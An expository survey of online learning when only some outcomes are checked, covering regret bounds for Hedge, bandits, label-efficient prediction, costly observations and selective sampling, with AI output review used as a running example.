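# Online learning when only some outputs are checked: label-efficient prediction, selective sampling, apple tasting and partial monitoring

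## The repeated prediction game, regret and what a check reveals

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies decisions made one after another, where a learner can use what it found out from earlier ones. ("Online" refers to the sequence, not the internet.) In the textbook version, the learner finds out the right answer after every decision. Label-efficient prediction, selective sampling, apple tasting and partial monitoring are versions in which it finds out only some of the time, because finding out costs money or only certain decisions produce any evidence.

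Suppose an AI system answers a million questions and reviewers can check only ten thousand of the answers. The problem is what anyone can guarantee about the other 99%, which go out unchecked. If the reviewers pick the 10,000 answers at random, they can estimate the share of wrong answers in the whole million to within about 1.4 percentage points, with 95% confidence. But an estimate does not reduce the number of errors. The system should improve from the checks while it is still answering questions, and those questions may change over time or come from people trying to trip it up. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (Russo, Celli and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar practical case, in which a content platform must decide whether to flag each new post as harmful and can send only a limited number of posts to human experts.

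### The game and its score

Each decision is a round, and T is the number of rounds. In every round the learner picks an action and incurs a loss between 0 and 1. For a question with a right answer, the loss is 0 if the reply is correct and 1 if it is wrong. A check reveals the true outcome of a round. The check budget m is the maximum number of checks the learner can make, and the check rate is q = m/T. In the example, m = 10,000 and q = 1%. Often the learner has N "experts", which are prediction rules such as ten differently trained models, and chooses one to follow in each round.

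Losses are usually assumed to be either random or adversarial. In the random case, each action has a fixed average loss and every round is an independent draw. The adversarial case makes no assumption about the losses, so the guarantee has to hold for every possible sequence. The "adversary" is mostly a way of describing the worst case. Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes an oblivious adversary, who fixes all the losses before the first round, from an adaptive one, who reacts to the learner's past actions.

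If anything can happen, no learner can promise a low loss. The right answers might be coin flips, and then half of all guesses are wrong whatever the method. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1995), in *How to Use Expert Advice*, therefore measured a learner against the best of its experts on the same sequence. That difference is the regret:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(a_t) \;-\; \min_{i} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(i)$$

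Here $a_t$ is the action taken in round t and $\ell_t(i)$ is the loss of expert i in that round. If the learner randomizes, the first sum is an expected value. An algorithm's worst-case regret is its largest regret over all loss sequences, and the minimax regret of a problem is the smallest worst-case regret of any algorithm.

The most important property of regret is how fast it grows with T. If it grows in proportion to T, the learner's average loss stays above that of the best expert by a fixed amount. If it grows more slowly, $R_T/T$ shrinks towards zero, and in the long run the learner's average loss is no worse than the best expert's. With regret of √T, for example, the average excess is 1/√T, which is 10% after a hundred rounds and 0.1% after a million. The literature calls a learner "no-regret" if its regret grows more slowly than T, even though its total regret may keep growing.

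Low regret doesn't guarantee few mistakes, because regret compares the learner only with the best expert. If that expert gets 30% of a million questions wrong, a learner with a regret of 1,000 may still give 301,000 wrong answers. The learner may also never stop making mistakes. *No-Regret Language Generation* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2026) studies a generator that must produce new valid outputs from an unknown language. In one of its examples, the possible outputs come in finite blocks of growing size, each with at most one invalid output. Demonstrations gradually use up every block, so the generator has to keep moving to new blocks and can keep producing invalid outputs forever. Even so, a suitable generator's mistake rate falls to zero.

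Li and colleagues also show with an example why the guarantee should cover all sequences at a given T, and not only the long run. Suppose that all outputs are valid except those in an unknown finite set. A suitable generator eventually stops producing outputs from the set, so its long-run error rate is zero. But for any T, the set can be chosen to contain all of the generator's first T outputs, so the long-run guarantee is no use to an operator who has to answer for the first million rounds.

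### Hedge, with every loss visible

In the full-information setting, the learner sees the loss of every expert after every round. An investor is in roughly this position, since the next day's prices show how each stock did, including the ones the investor did not buy.

The obvious method is to follow whichever expert has the best record so far. When outcomes are random, its regret against the action with the lowest average loss stays below a constant however long the game lasts. Against an adversary it fails, as does every other deterministic method. Suppose one expert always says yes and the other always says no. The adversary can work out the learner's next guess and make the opposite answer correct, so the learner is wrong in all T rounds. The two experts' mistakes add up to T, so one of them has made at most T/2, and the regret is at least T/2.

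Hedge, also known as exponential weights, gets around this by randomizing. It takes three lines:

1. Keep a running total $L_{t-1}(i)$ of the past losses of each expert i.
2. In round t, follow expert i with probability proportional to $\exp(-\eta L_{t-1}(i))$.
3. Observe the losses of all N experts and add them to the totals.

The learning rate η sets how fast the learner abandons an expert with a bad record. The best η for N = 10 and T = 1,000,000 is about 0.0043. At that rate, an expert with 100 more errors than the leader still gets about 65% of the leader's probability, and one with 1,000 more gets about 1.4%.

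The proof tracks a single quantity, the total weight $W_t = \sum_i \exp(-\eta L_t(i))$, which starts at N. Whenever Hedge suffers an expected loss of $\bar\ell_t$, the weight shrinks: a standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, gives $\ln(W_t/W_{t-1}) \le -\eta\bar\ell_t + \eta^2/8$. On the other side, the total weight can never fall below the weight of the best expert alone, $\exp(-\eta \min_i L_T(i))$. If Hedge lost much more than the best expert, the first fact would push the total below that floor. Adding up over all rounds gives

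$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \;\le\; \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}$$

The first term is the price of learning slowly and the second is the price of overreacting to noise. They balance at $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$, and the bound becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2}\ln N}$$

For ten experts and a million rounds, this bound is about 1,073 more errors than the best expert makes, or roughly one extra error per thousand questions. The bound grows slowly with the number of experts, reaching about 1,859 for a thousand of them. A learner that does not know T in advance can lower η as it goes, for which Seldin gives a bound of √(T ln N), or about 1,517 with ten experts.

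No algorithm does better in the worst case, at least when N and T are large. Suppose every expert's loss in every round is a fair coin flip. Any learner then expects to lose T/2, but the luckiest of the N experts loses about √((T/2) ln N) less than that, because it is the best of N tries. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that the minimax regret approaches this gap. Regret is lower on most sequences. If the learner knows beforehand that the best expert will make at most 10,000 errors in the million rounds, a bound from the same paper limits the regret to about 153.

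The bound does, however, grow with the scale of the losses. *Efficient Online Submodular Maximization with Bandit Feedback* (2026) states that it is multiplied by B when rewards range from 0 to B, and the same holds for losses. So if the worst single answer can do as much harm as a thousand ordinary errors, the bound rises from 1,073 to more than a million, which is worse than an ordinary error on every question. Arguments from average performance therefore need a setting where a small number of decisions can't do much harm, which AI safety researchers call low-stakes.

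### Seeing only one's own result

Line 3 of Hedge is where the trouble starts. With bandit feedback the learner sees the loss of the action it took and nothing else. A doctor sees how the patient fared on the treatment given and never learns how the same patient would have done on another. (The name comes from slot machines, the "one-armed bandits", where a gambler learns only about the arm he pulls.)

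The standard adversarial algorithm, EXP3, runs Hedge on losses estimated by importance weighting, which divides each observed loss by the probability of having observed it. Seldin derives a regret bound of √(2TN ln N) for EXP3, about 6,786 in the running example. The same style of proof, without the sharper lemma, gives √(2T ln N) for Hedge, about 2,146. Seeing only one loss in ten thus multiplies the bound by √10, a little over three. Most of that increase is unavoidable, since every bandit algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least order √(NT).

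The learner now has to explore by taking actions that look inferior in order to find out whether they are. Under full information, it never has a reason to explore.

### Perfect rules, imperfect rules and the Littlestone dimension

Bounds that contain ln N are useless when there are infinitely many rules, as with all cut-offs on a continuous scale. Researchers then measure the difficulty of a class of rules by something other than its size, and they distinguish two settings. In the realizable setting, some rule in the class is right in every round, so the best rule has zero loss and regret is the number of mistakes. In the agnostic setting, no rule has to be perfect, and regret is again the learner's excess loss over the best rule.

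For yes-or-no labels, the Littlestone dimension measures difficulty. It is named after Nick Littlestone, who introduced the mistake-counting model in the 1980s. The definition uses a tree of questions in which each question has one branch for the label 0 and one for the label 1, and all paths from top to bottom have the same length. A class of rules "shatters" the tree if, for every path, some rule in the class answers each question on the path with the label the path follows. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest tree that the class shatters.

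An adversary can use such a tree to force d mistakes in d rounds. It asks the question at the top, declares the learner's guess wrong, follows the branch for the opposite label, and repeats. Some rule in the class still fits every label at the end. Littlestone also showed that a deterministic learner can always keep to at most d mistakes. His algorithm takes the rules consistent with the labels so far, splits them by the label they give to the current question, and predicts the label of the group with the larger dimension. Each mistake lowers the dimension of the remaining rules, so there can be at most d mistakes.

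For example, suppose each answer carries a risk score from 1 to 7, and the reviewers regard every score from some unknown cut-off upward as unsafe. There are eight possible rules, counting the one under which nothing is unsafe. The adversary asks about score 4. Four rules make this score unsafe and four make it safe, so the adversary can call either guess wrong and still have four rules left. The next question leaves two rules and the one after that leaves one, for a total of three mistakes. A learner who follows the majority of the remaining rules never makes a fourth, because every mistake eliminates at least half of them. In general, c cut-offs have dimension ⌊log₂ c⌋. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) restates this result and proves it in a few lines. With a million cut-offs, a learner who follows the majority makes at most 19 mistakes, however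 long the stream. If the cut-off can be any number between 0 and 1, the adversary can keep halving the range of possible cut-offs forever, so the dimension is infinite.

The optimal regret in the agnostic setting also depends on d. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) proved in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* that it is of order √(kd) + d, where k is the number of mistakes the best rule makes. The regret is therefore of order d, regardless of T, when the best rule is perfect, and grows as √T when that rule errs at a steady rate, because k is then proportional to T.

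All of this assumes that the learner sees the correct label each time. If a mistake goes unnoticed, the learner eliminates no rules and can repeat the mistake.

### What a check can reveal

"Only some outputs are checked" covers quite different arrangements, and the achievable regret depends heavily on which one applies.

Problems differ in how the outputs to be checked are selected. The learner may choose them, using its budget of checks on the rounds where it expects to gain most. A rule, such as a lottery or a fixed schedule, may select them instead. Or the learner's action may itself determine whether the output is checked, with no separate choice. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, mention spam filters as an example of this last case. Users see the messages the filter lets through and can notice its errors, but they often never look at what it files as spam.

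An exercise in Seldin shows how much this can matter. In the ordinary bandit game with random outcomes, regret grows with the logarithm of T. Now let the player still observe one reward per round, but allow it to be the reward of any action, whether or not the player took that action. Regret stops growing with T altogether. The player has exactly as many observations as before and no longer has to take a bad action to learn about it. (For adversarial outcomes, Seldin notes, the effect is more complicated.)

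A check made after the learner acts can improve later decisions but cannot correct an error in the current round. If the check comes before the action, the reviewer's verdict can replace the learner's guess, which prevents a loss in that round as well as informing the learner. Russo and colleagues study this second kind of check, which reveals the round's best action before the learner acts.

Checks also differ in what they reveal. When reviewers establish the correct answer to a yes-or-no question, the learner can work out every expert's loss, so the round becomes a full-information round. If they only grade the system's answer, and many other answers were possible, the round is closer to a bandit round. The signal can also be something other than a loss. For example, a shop that quotes a price learns whether the customer bought, but not how much the customer would have paid.

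Problems also differ in what the learner sees in unchecked rounds. In one version of the problem that Russo and colleagues analyse, the learner sees all losses after every round, so a check only gives it information earlier. In another, it sees losses only in the rounds it checks. The language generator of Li and colleagues never gets feedback on whether its own outputs are valid, but it receives a fresh valid example in every round, and for some classes of languages that is enough to keep its number of mistakes sublinear.

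## Checking a random share of outcomes on a fixed budget

In label-efficient prediction, a problem that Helmbold and Panizza posed in 1997, the learner acts in each round and then decides whether to check the true outcome. It can check at most m times in T rounds. In the other rounds it gets no feedback, not even whether its own answer was right. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz determined the best achievable regret up to a constant factor in *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction* (2005), which extends their 2004 conference paper of almost the same title. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006) gives full proofs.

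### Hedge with a coin

The algorithm is Hedge plus a biased coin. Set the check rate q = m/T and start every expert's estimated total loss, $\tilde L(i)$, at zero. Then, in each round:

1. Follow expert i with probability proportional to $\exp(-\eta \tilde L(i))$.
2. After acting, flip a coin that lands heads with probability q.
3. On heads, check the outcome, work out the loss of every expert, divide each loss by q and add it to that expert's total. On tails, leave the totals alone.

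The division in line 3 is importance weighting, which EXP3 also uses. At a check rate of 1%, an error found in a check counts as 100 errors, to account for the rounds whose outcomes the learner did not see. The estimated loss $\tilde\ell_t(i)$ is $\ell_t(i)/q$ with probability $q$ and zero otherwise, so its expected value is the true loss.

Checking only a random share of outcomes makes the learner's error estimates noisy. If an expert makes 300,000 errors in a million rounds and the learner checks 1% of outcomes, the estimate of the expert's total errors has a standard deviation of about 5,450. The learner therefore has to react more cautiously to each round's estimates than it would with full information.

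The coin flips have to be unpredictable. If the checks fell on every hundredth round, an adversary could make the worst expert right in those rounds and wrong in the others. With the coin, it has to choose each round's outcome before the flip, and the guarantee holds even if the adversary knows every earlier flip.

### Deriving the bound

The proof follows the total weight $W_t = \sum_i \exp(-\eta \tilde L_t(i))$, as it did for Hedge. Write $p_t(i)$ for the probability of following expert i in round t. Two elementary inequalities, $e^{-x} \le 1 - x + x^2/2$ for x ≥ 0 and $\ln(1+x) \le x$, give

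$$\ln\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}} \;\le\; -\eta \sum_i p_t(i)\,\tilde\ell_t(i) \;+\; \frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_i p_t(i)\,\tilde\ell_t(i)^2$$

As before, the final total is at least the weight of any single expert k, here $\exp(-\eta\tilde L_T(k))$. Adding up the inequality over all rounds and rearranging leads to

$$\sum_{t,i} p_t(i)\,\tilde\ell_t(i) - \tilde L_T(k) \;\le\; \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{t,i} p_t(i)\,\tilde\ell_t(i)^2$$

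Now take averages over the coin flips. On the left, the estimates turn into true losses, so the left side becomes the learner's expected loss minus that of expert k. On the right, the squared estimate is $\ell_t(i)^2/q^2$ with probability q, which averages to at most 1/q. The result is

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \;\le\; \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{2q}$$

With full information the second term was ηT/8. It is now larger by a factor of 1/q, and by another factor of four because this proof uses a cruder inequality. The two terms balance at $\eta = \sqrt{2q\ln N/T}$, and since q = m/T, the bound becomes

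$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \;\le\; T\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{m}}$$

With ten experts, a million rounds and a 1% check rate, the best η is about 0.0002. Each checked error then lowers the expert's weight by about 2%.

A shorter argument gives the same rate. The checked rounds form an ordinary full-information game of about m rounds, and because they are chosen at random, each one represents T/m rounds of the real game. *Agnostic Continuous-Time Online Learning* (Devulapalli, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that any learner with regret R(m) in a full-information game of m rounds can achieve regret T·R(m)/m with m randomly timed checks. Hedge's regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 107.3, and multiplying by T/m = 100 gives 10,730. The formula above gives twice that only because it relies on a cruder inequality.

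Their argument also covers infinite classes of rules. For a class of Littlestone dimension d, the regret is of order T√(d/m) up to logarithmic factors, and they prove that no algorithm can do better.

### The number of checks matters, and the rate does not

Dividing the bound by the number of rounds, T, gives an average excess loss per round of at most √(2 ln N/m). This depends on how many checks the learner makes, not on the share of rounds they cover. The table shows the bound for ten experts and a million rounds.

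| Checks (m) | Check rate (q) | Bound on regret | Bound on average excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 2,146 | 0.21 points |
| 100,000 | 10% | 6,786 | 0.68 points |
| 10,000 | 1% | 21,460 | 2.1 points |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 67,861 | 6.8 points |

The last column would be the same for a billion rounds. Ten thousand checks would cover 0.001% of the answers, and the system's error rate would still be at most 2.1 percentage points above the best expert's. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi say that m plays the role of a sample size. Similarly, an opinion poll's margin of error depends on how many people the pollster asks and hardly at all on the size of the country.

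With 10,000 checks in a billion rounds, the bound on total regret is 21.5 million excess errors. If an operator keeps the number of checks fixed while traffic grows, the bound on average regret stays the same, but the bound on total regret grows in proportion to traffic. If the operator instead fixes the check rate q, the bound on total regret is √(2T ln N/q), which grows only as √T. Checking 1% of rounds then makes the bound ten times as large as checking all of them.

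The bound in the 10% row equals the bound for EXP3 with ten actions. Judging by these bounds, seeing all ten losses in one round out of ten is as useful as seeing one loss in every round.

### Why a cleverer choice of rounds doesn't help in the worst case

The lower bound uses two experts, one that always predicts yes and one that always predicts no. One of the two answers, picked at random before the game, is correct with probability ½ + ε in each round, independently of the other rounds. Each time the learner gives the other answer, its expected loss is 2ε higher.

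The learner needs on the order of 1/ε² outcomes to learn which answer is the favourite. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi set ε to 1/(4√m), which is just small enough that the learner's best guess is still wrong with probability at least 28% after all m checks. The expected regret is therefore at least 2ε × 0.28 × T, or 0.14·T/√m.

It makes no difference which rounds the learner checks, because the outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution and the amount of information the learner gets depends only on how many it checks. With 10,000 checks in a million rounds, the favourite is correct 50.25% of the time and every learner has a regret of at least 1,400. The upper bound for two experts is 11,774, about eight times larger, but both bounds depend on T and m in the same way.

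For more experts, the proof uses log₂ N separate favourites. The learner sees which one applies in each round, and the N experts represent all possible combinations of guesses about them. The learner must divide its m checks among the log₂ N favourites, which raises the lower bound to order T√(log₂ N/m). This also matches the upper bound's dependence on N.

This construction is hard because the best expert is wrong almost half the time. At the other extreme, suppose that one expert is always right. Since an estimated loss is never larger than 1/q, its square is at most 1/q times the loss itself. Putting this into the inequality above and setting η = q limits the expected number of errors to 2T ln N/m. That is about 461 in a million rounds with 10,000 checks, compared with 21,460 in the general case. An error can still go unnoticed for a hundred rounds or so, but a single observed error is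 strong evidence against an expert when the best one makes none. For a best expert with total loss L*, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give a bound of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{T L^* \ln(NT)}{m}} + \frac{T\ln(NT)}{m}$$

On easier sequences, the learner can also choose adaptively which rounds to check, as in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023). If the check comes before the action, Russo and colleagues obtain regret of order T² ln N/m² for large enough m.

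### How few checks are enough

The average excess √(2 ln N/m) goes to zero whenever m goes to infinity, however slowly, so for a known T the expected average regret does too. Game theorists usually ask for a stronger property, Hannan consistency, which requires the actual average regret, not just its expected value, to tend to zero with probability one as the number of rounds goes to infinity.

Even this needs very few checks. The 2004 paper shows that about (ln T)(ln ln T)² are enough, and the textbook lowers this slightly to any number that grows faster than log T · log log T. The proof divides time into epochs of lengths 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and restarts the algorithm in each. There are only about log₂ T epochs, and each needs somewhat more checks than the one before so that the algorithm fails in only finitely many of them.

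The first formula gives about 95 checks for a million rounds and about 190 for a billion. It describes only the limit as T grows, so these numbers are not recommended budgets. With 95 checks and ten experts, the bound on the average excess is 22 percentage points. Lowering the bound to 2.1 points takes 10,000 checks at any T.

### Hard budgets and predictable checks

A coin with q = m/T produces m checks only on average. With m = 10,000, the actual number has a standard deviation of about 100, and an operator with a fixed number of reviewer hours may not be able to go over. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi handle this by lowering the coin's bias a little, to

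$$q = \frac{m - \sqrt{2m\ln(4/\delta)}}{T}$$

where δ is the acceptable probability of failure. For δ = 1%, the learner aims for 9,654 checks instead of 10,000. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, it stays within budget and its regret up to any round is at most

$$2T\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{m}} + 6T\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4N/\delta)}{m}}$$

The dependence on m is the same as before, but the constants are much larger. In the running example the formula gives about 203,000, or 20 percentage points, almost ten times the bound on the expected regret. Some of the difference comes from slack in the proof. At realistic values of m, the theorem gives an operator who needs near-certainty a much weaker guarantee than the bound on the expected regret suggests.

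Checks can be spaced more evenly by making one at a random round in every block of, say, a hundred. Devulapalli and colleagues prove that this works when the stream is fixed in advance but fails when it can depend on earlier checks. Once the check in a block is over, an adversary knows there won't be another until the next block. Their adversary asks a question on which two rules agree until the check happens, then one on which they disagree for the rest of the block. The learner never sees the answer to the disputed question and can only guess. Disputed questions take up half the rounds on average, so the regret is at least T/4 however many blocks there are.

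Independent coin flips don't have this weakness, because a check in one round doesn't change the chance of a check in the next. For learners that schedule their checks, the same paper fixes the problem by drawing the time of the next check from a window that begins at the previous one. This makes the gaps between checks uneven, so the learner has to weight each observed loss by one minus the gap's share of the window. With both changes, the regret is again of order T√(d/m), up to logarithmic factors.

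In a "lazy" version of the coin-flip algorithm, the learner follows the same expert until the next check and only then draws again, so it changes experts at most as often as it checks. This is useful if each expert is a separately deployed model and switching between them takes substantial resources. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi state that the bound on expected regret still holds against an oblivious adversary.

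### Putting a price on checks

So far the budget came from outside. Suppose instead that the operator can buy any number of checks at a price of c each, measured in errors, so that c = 1 means a check costs as much as one wrong answer. The operator wants to minimize the sum of the two costs:

$$T\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{m}} + cm$$

Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives

$$m = T^{2/3}\left(\frac{\ln N}{2c^2}\right)^{1/3}, \qquad \text{total cost} = 3\,T^{2/3}\left(\frac{c\ln N}{2}\right)^{1/3}$$

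For ten experts, a million rounds and c = 1, the best number of checks is about 10,500 and the total is about 31,400. Regret makes up two thirds of this total and the checks make up one third, and the split is the same for any values of T, N and c. If a check counts as much as ten errors (c = 10), the best number of checks falls to about 2,260 and the total rises to about 67,700.

The number of checks and the total cost both grow as T^(2/3), which is slower than T but faster than the √T cost of a learner who sees every outcome for free. The best check rate falls as the game gets longer. At c = 1, it is about 1% over a million rounds and about 0.1% over a billion.

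The exponent does not depend on this particular algorithm. If two experts' error rates differ by Δ, telling them apart takes on the order of 1/Δ² checks, which cost c/Δ² in total. Following the wrong expert throughout adds a loss of TΔ. When Δ is large, few checks are needed, and when it is tiny, following the wrong expert adds little loss. The worst case is where the two quantities are equal, at Δ = (c/T)^(1/3), and each is then c^(1/3)T^(2/3). With c = 1 and a million rounds, Δ is one percentage point and each quantity is 10,000. *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues, 2023) proves a lower bound of the same order for bandit problems in which the learner must pay to see its reward. The paper's motivating examples are content moderation and the supervision of AI systems by human assessors. One of its algorithms uses this comparison directly and stops paying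 for labels once the remaining differences between actions are too small to be worth resolving.

Tucker and colleagues also give a general recipe. It takes any bandit algorithm whose regret after n observed rounds is at most K√n, and has it check the outcome in each of the first (TK/2c)^(2/3) rounds and in none afterwards. With K = √(2 ln N), this is the same number of checks as in the formula above. But all the checks now come at the beginning, which is safe only if the world doesn't change. Schur, Lago and Fiez prove in *The Price of Knowledge* that when rewards are random with fixed averages, any strategy can be rearranged to make all its observations first and then commit to one action, without raising its expected cost. Against an adversary, checking only at the beginning can fail badly. If one expert is right in the first 10,500 rounds and wrong in all the rest, and another does the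 opposite, the learner will follow the wrong expert for almost the entire game. Spreading the checks at random over all T rounds protects the learner from this.

Schur and colleagues also let the price depend on the action. Their example is evaluating generative AI, where checking a short factual answer is easy but checking a long derivation or a piece of code takes expert effort. For a finite set of unrelated actions, their bound still grows as T^(2/3), with the sum of all the actions' prices in place of the single price.

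### Paying for the inputs as well

In many applications the evidence for a prediction costs money too. A diagnostic system can order tests before it recommends a treatment, and a factory can test a device before declaring it free of defects. Zolghadr, Bartók and colleagues (2013) call this problem online probing in *Online Learning with Costly Features and Labels*. In each round the learner chooses which feature values to buy, makes a prediction, and can then pay to see the true label. Its regret includes everything it spends. The best predictor in hindsight also pays for the features it uses, but not for labels, which it doesn't need.

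That difference determines how fast regret grows. If labels are free, the minimax regret grows as √T even when features cost money, because the competitor must also buy its features. If labels have a positive price, each one adds its full cost to the regret, and the rate rises to T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The rate is the same if the learner buys all the features whenever it buys a label. Label-efficient prediction is a special case, and the T^(2/3) rate also appears in a wider class of games with partial feedback.

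The learner can calculate the losses of all predictors that use only the features it has bought, but in general it cannot calculate the losses of the others. With d features, there are 2^d sets of features it could buy, and Zolghadr and colleagues prove that regret grows exponentially with d in the worst case, even when labels are free. For 20 features, the factor √(2^d) in their upper bound is 1,024.

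Linear predictors with squared error are an exception. Their loss is a sum of terms that each involve at most two features, so the learner can estimate it by importance weighting, dividing each observed product of two features by the probability of buying both. This works for every linear predictor, including those that use features the learner did not buy in that round, and it reduces the regret to order √(dT), up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm's running time is still exponential in d.

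*Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations* (2014) studies a bandit problem in which the learner can observe any number of the N rewards in a round and pays c for each one. Its algorithm's regret, including payments, is of order (cN ln N)^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + √(T ln N), and the paper's lower bounds match this up to logarithmic factors. Observing all N rewards costs cN, and replacing c with cN in the total-cost formula above gives the same leading term. *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (2024) gave the first algorithm for this problem with guarantees for both random and adversarial rewards.

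### When losses vary little

Dividing by a small q is harmful because it magnifies the whole loss, including the part that the learner could have predicted. *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (Mitra and Gopalan, 2019) instead divides only the difference between the actual loss and a forecast. The learner forecasts the next round's loss by averaging a small random sample of past losses. It uses the forecast as its estimate in unchecked rounds, and adds the divided difference to the forecast in checked rounds. The estimate is still correct on average, and it has little noise if losses stay close to their usual level.

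The regret then depends on Q*, the sum of the squared deviations of the best expert's losses from their mean. Under a condition on q and Q*, it is of order √(Q*T ln N/m). In the worst case Q* is proportional to T, and the order of the regret is unchanged. Mitra and Gopalan calculate that if both Q* and m are about √T, the regret falls from order T^(3/4) to order √T. When each check adds to the learner's loss, the order of the regret changes from T^(2/3) to (Q*T)^(1/3).

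The practical gain is smaller than these rates suggest. The condition requires qQ* to be at least 1,458·N²·ln(NT), which is more than two million for ten experts and a million rounds. Losses between 0 and 1 can't produce a Q* above T/4, or 250,000, so the condition fails here even if the learner checks every round. When answers are either right or wrong, an expert with error rate p has a Q* of Tp(1 − p), so its variation is low only if it is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. The method is more useful for graded losses, such as costs or delays, over very long games.

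### Rationing the advice instead of the outcomes

Outcomes are sometimes free while the experts' opinions are expensive. An investor sees every day's prices but may have to pay each financial adviser for a recommendation. Seldin, Bartlett and Crammer (2013), in *Advice-Efficient Prediction with Expert Advice*, allow the learner to consult only M of its N experts in each round. The learner picks one expert by Hedge's probabilities and follows it, then picks M − 1 of the others uniformly at random and asks them too. When the outcome arrives, it can calculate the losses of the M experts it consulted. It divides each by the probability of having consulted that expert, which for an expert with Hedge probability p is

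$$p + (1-p)\,\frac{M-1}{N-1}$$

The regret is at most 2√((N/M)·T ln N). With ten experts and a million rounds, this bound is about 3,035 if the learner asks all of them, 4,292 if it asks five, and 9,597 if it asks only one. The share of experts it asks, M/N, enters the bound in the same way as the check rate q does when outcomes are scarce. Asking at least two experts also limits the estimated losses to at most (N − 1)/(M − 1), whereas with a single expert the divisor p can be arbitrarily small, which makes the estimates arbitrarily large.

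Seldin and colleagues left open the case where the learner can consult only M of N experts each round and sees only the loss of the action it took. Kale (2014), in *Multiarmed Bandits With Limited Expert Advice*, settled this case for K actions. The best possible regret after T rounds is √(min(K, M)·(N/M)·T), up to logarithmic factors. When M is at most K, this reduces to √(NT), so consulting more experts does not improve the rate until their number exceeds the number of actions.

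Seeing a second expert's forecast each round can help much more when the outcomes are random and the loss is strongly convex, as squared error is. Saad and Blanchard (2021), in *Fast rates for prediction with limited expert advice*, study the final prediction after T training rounds. If the learner sees one expert per round, its excess error over the best expert is at least of order 1/√T in the worst case. If it sees two per round and can average two in its final prediction, the excess falls to order 1/T, apart from logarithmic factors. A learner that sees two forecasts in the same round can estimate how far apart they usually are, which it can't do by consulting the experts one at a time. It discards experts that are clearly worse than another, picks two of the rest that disagree strongly, and predicts their average. The squared error of that average is lower than the average of the two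 experts' squared errors, by an amount that grows with the square of their disagreement.

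## Checking when the learner is unsure

In selective sampling, the learner sees the input, makes its prediction, and then uses its own uncertainty to decide whether to request the true label. It can therefore check a question that splits ten experts five to five more often than one on which they all agree, whereas flipping a biased coin to choose the checks gives both questions the same chance. Mistakes in unchecked rounds still count, although the learner never finds out about them.

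Choosing carefully which rounds to check cannot improve the worst case, because the lower bound for label-efficient prediction still applies, but it can greatly reduce the number of checks needed on easier streams.

### One perfect expert

Suppose the learner knows that one of the N experts is always right, but not which one. In the algorithms in *Some Label Efficient Learning Results* (Helmbold and Panizza, 1997), the learner keeps a list of survivors, the experts that have agreed with every label checked so far, and follows their majority. If all the survivors agree, they must be right, so the learner doesn't need to check. The paper counts a mistake only if the learner was wrong and did not check, because a learner that has asked for a label can often wait for it before acting.

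By this count, a learner that checks every disagreement makes no mistakes. It needs at most N − 1 checks, however many rounds there are, because each check eliminates at least one expert. With ten experts, that is at most nine checks.

The budget starts to matter when the experts far outnumber the checks. If m is at most N/3, an adversary can force any learner that follows the majority to make at least 2T/(9m) mistakes on average. The adversary divides the game into 3m equal blocks and has a different expert dissent from all the others in each block. It then picks one of these 3m dissenters at random to be the perfect expert. With probability at least 2/3, the learner makes no check in that expert's block and is wrong in all T/(3m) of its rounds.

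A simple learner comes within a factor of order log N of this lower bound. When the remaining experts disagree, it checks with probability m/T. It makes at most (T − m)·log₂N/m mistakes on average, because each mistake it catches eliminates at least half of the remaining experts. With 1,000 experts, 100 checks and a million rounds, the lower bound is about 2,200 mistakes and the upper bound about 99,600.

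The learner can do better by taking the split among the survivors into account. If r is the share of survivors in the minority and M is the number of mistakes the learner is prepared to make, Helmbold and Panizza set the probability of a check to

$$p(r) = \frac{\log_2 N}{\log_2 N + M \log_2(1/r)}$$

For 1,000 experts and M = 1,000, this is 0.99% when the experts split evenly and 0.1% when only one disagrees with the rest. If that one expert is right, a single check eliminates the other 999, so the learner can check such rounds a tenth as often.

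As with a fixed-rate coin, the checks have to be unpredictable. The smallest interesting game has three experts, two rounds and one check, and the experts split two against one in the first round. The best learner checks that round with probability 2/3. If the majority was right, a check leaves two experts, and the learner has to guess between them in the last round, so it makes 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 mistakes on average. If the minority was right, the learner makes a mistake only when it doesn't check, which happens 1/3 of the time. Helmbold and Panizza prove that for a fixed number of checks m, the number of mistakes under best play grows in proportion to T − m, where T is the number of rounds. With three experts and 1,000 rounds, the learner therefore makes 333 mistakes on average if it has one check and none if it has two.

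### Weighing the disagreement

Castro and colleagues extended this approach to experts who all make mistakes. They count every wrong prediction, checked or not, and look for the lowest probability of checking at which the learner keeps the same regret bound as one that sees every label.

With a perfect expert, that probability is 1/log₂(1/r). If the learner makes a mistake and checks the label, log₂ of the number of surviving experts falls by at least log₂(1/r). Multiplying this by the probability of checking gives an average fall of at least one per mistake. Since the logarithm starts at log₂N, the expected number of mistakes is at most log₂N, the same bound as when the learner checks every label.

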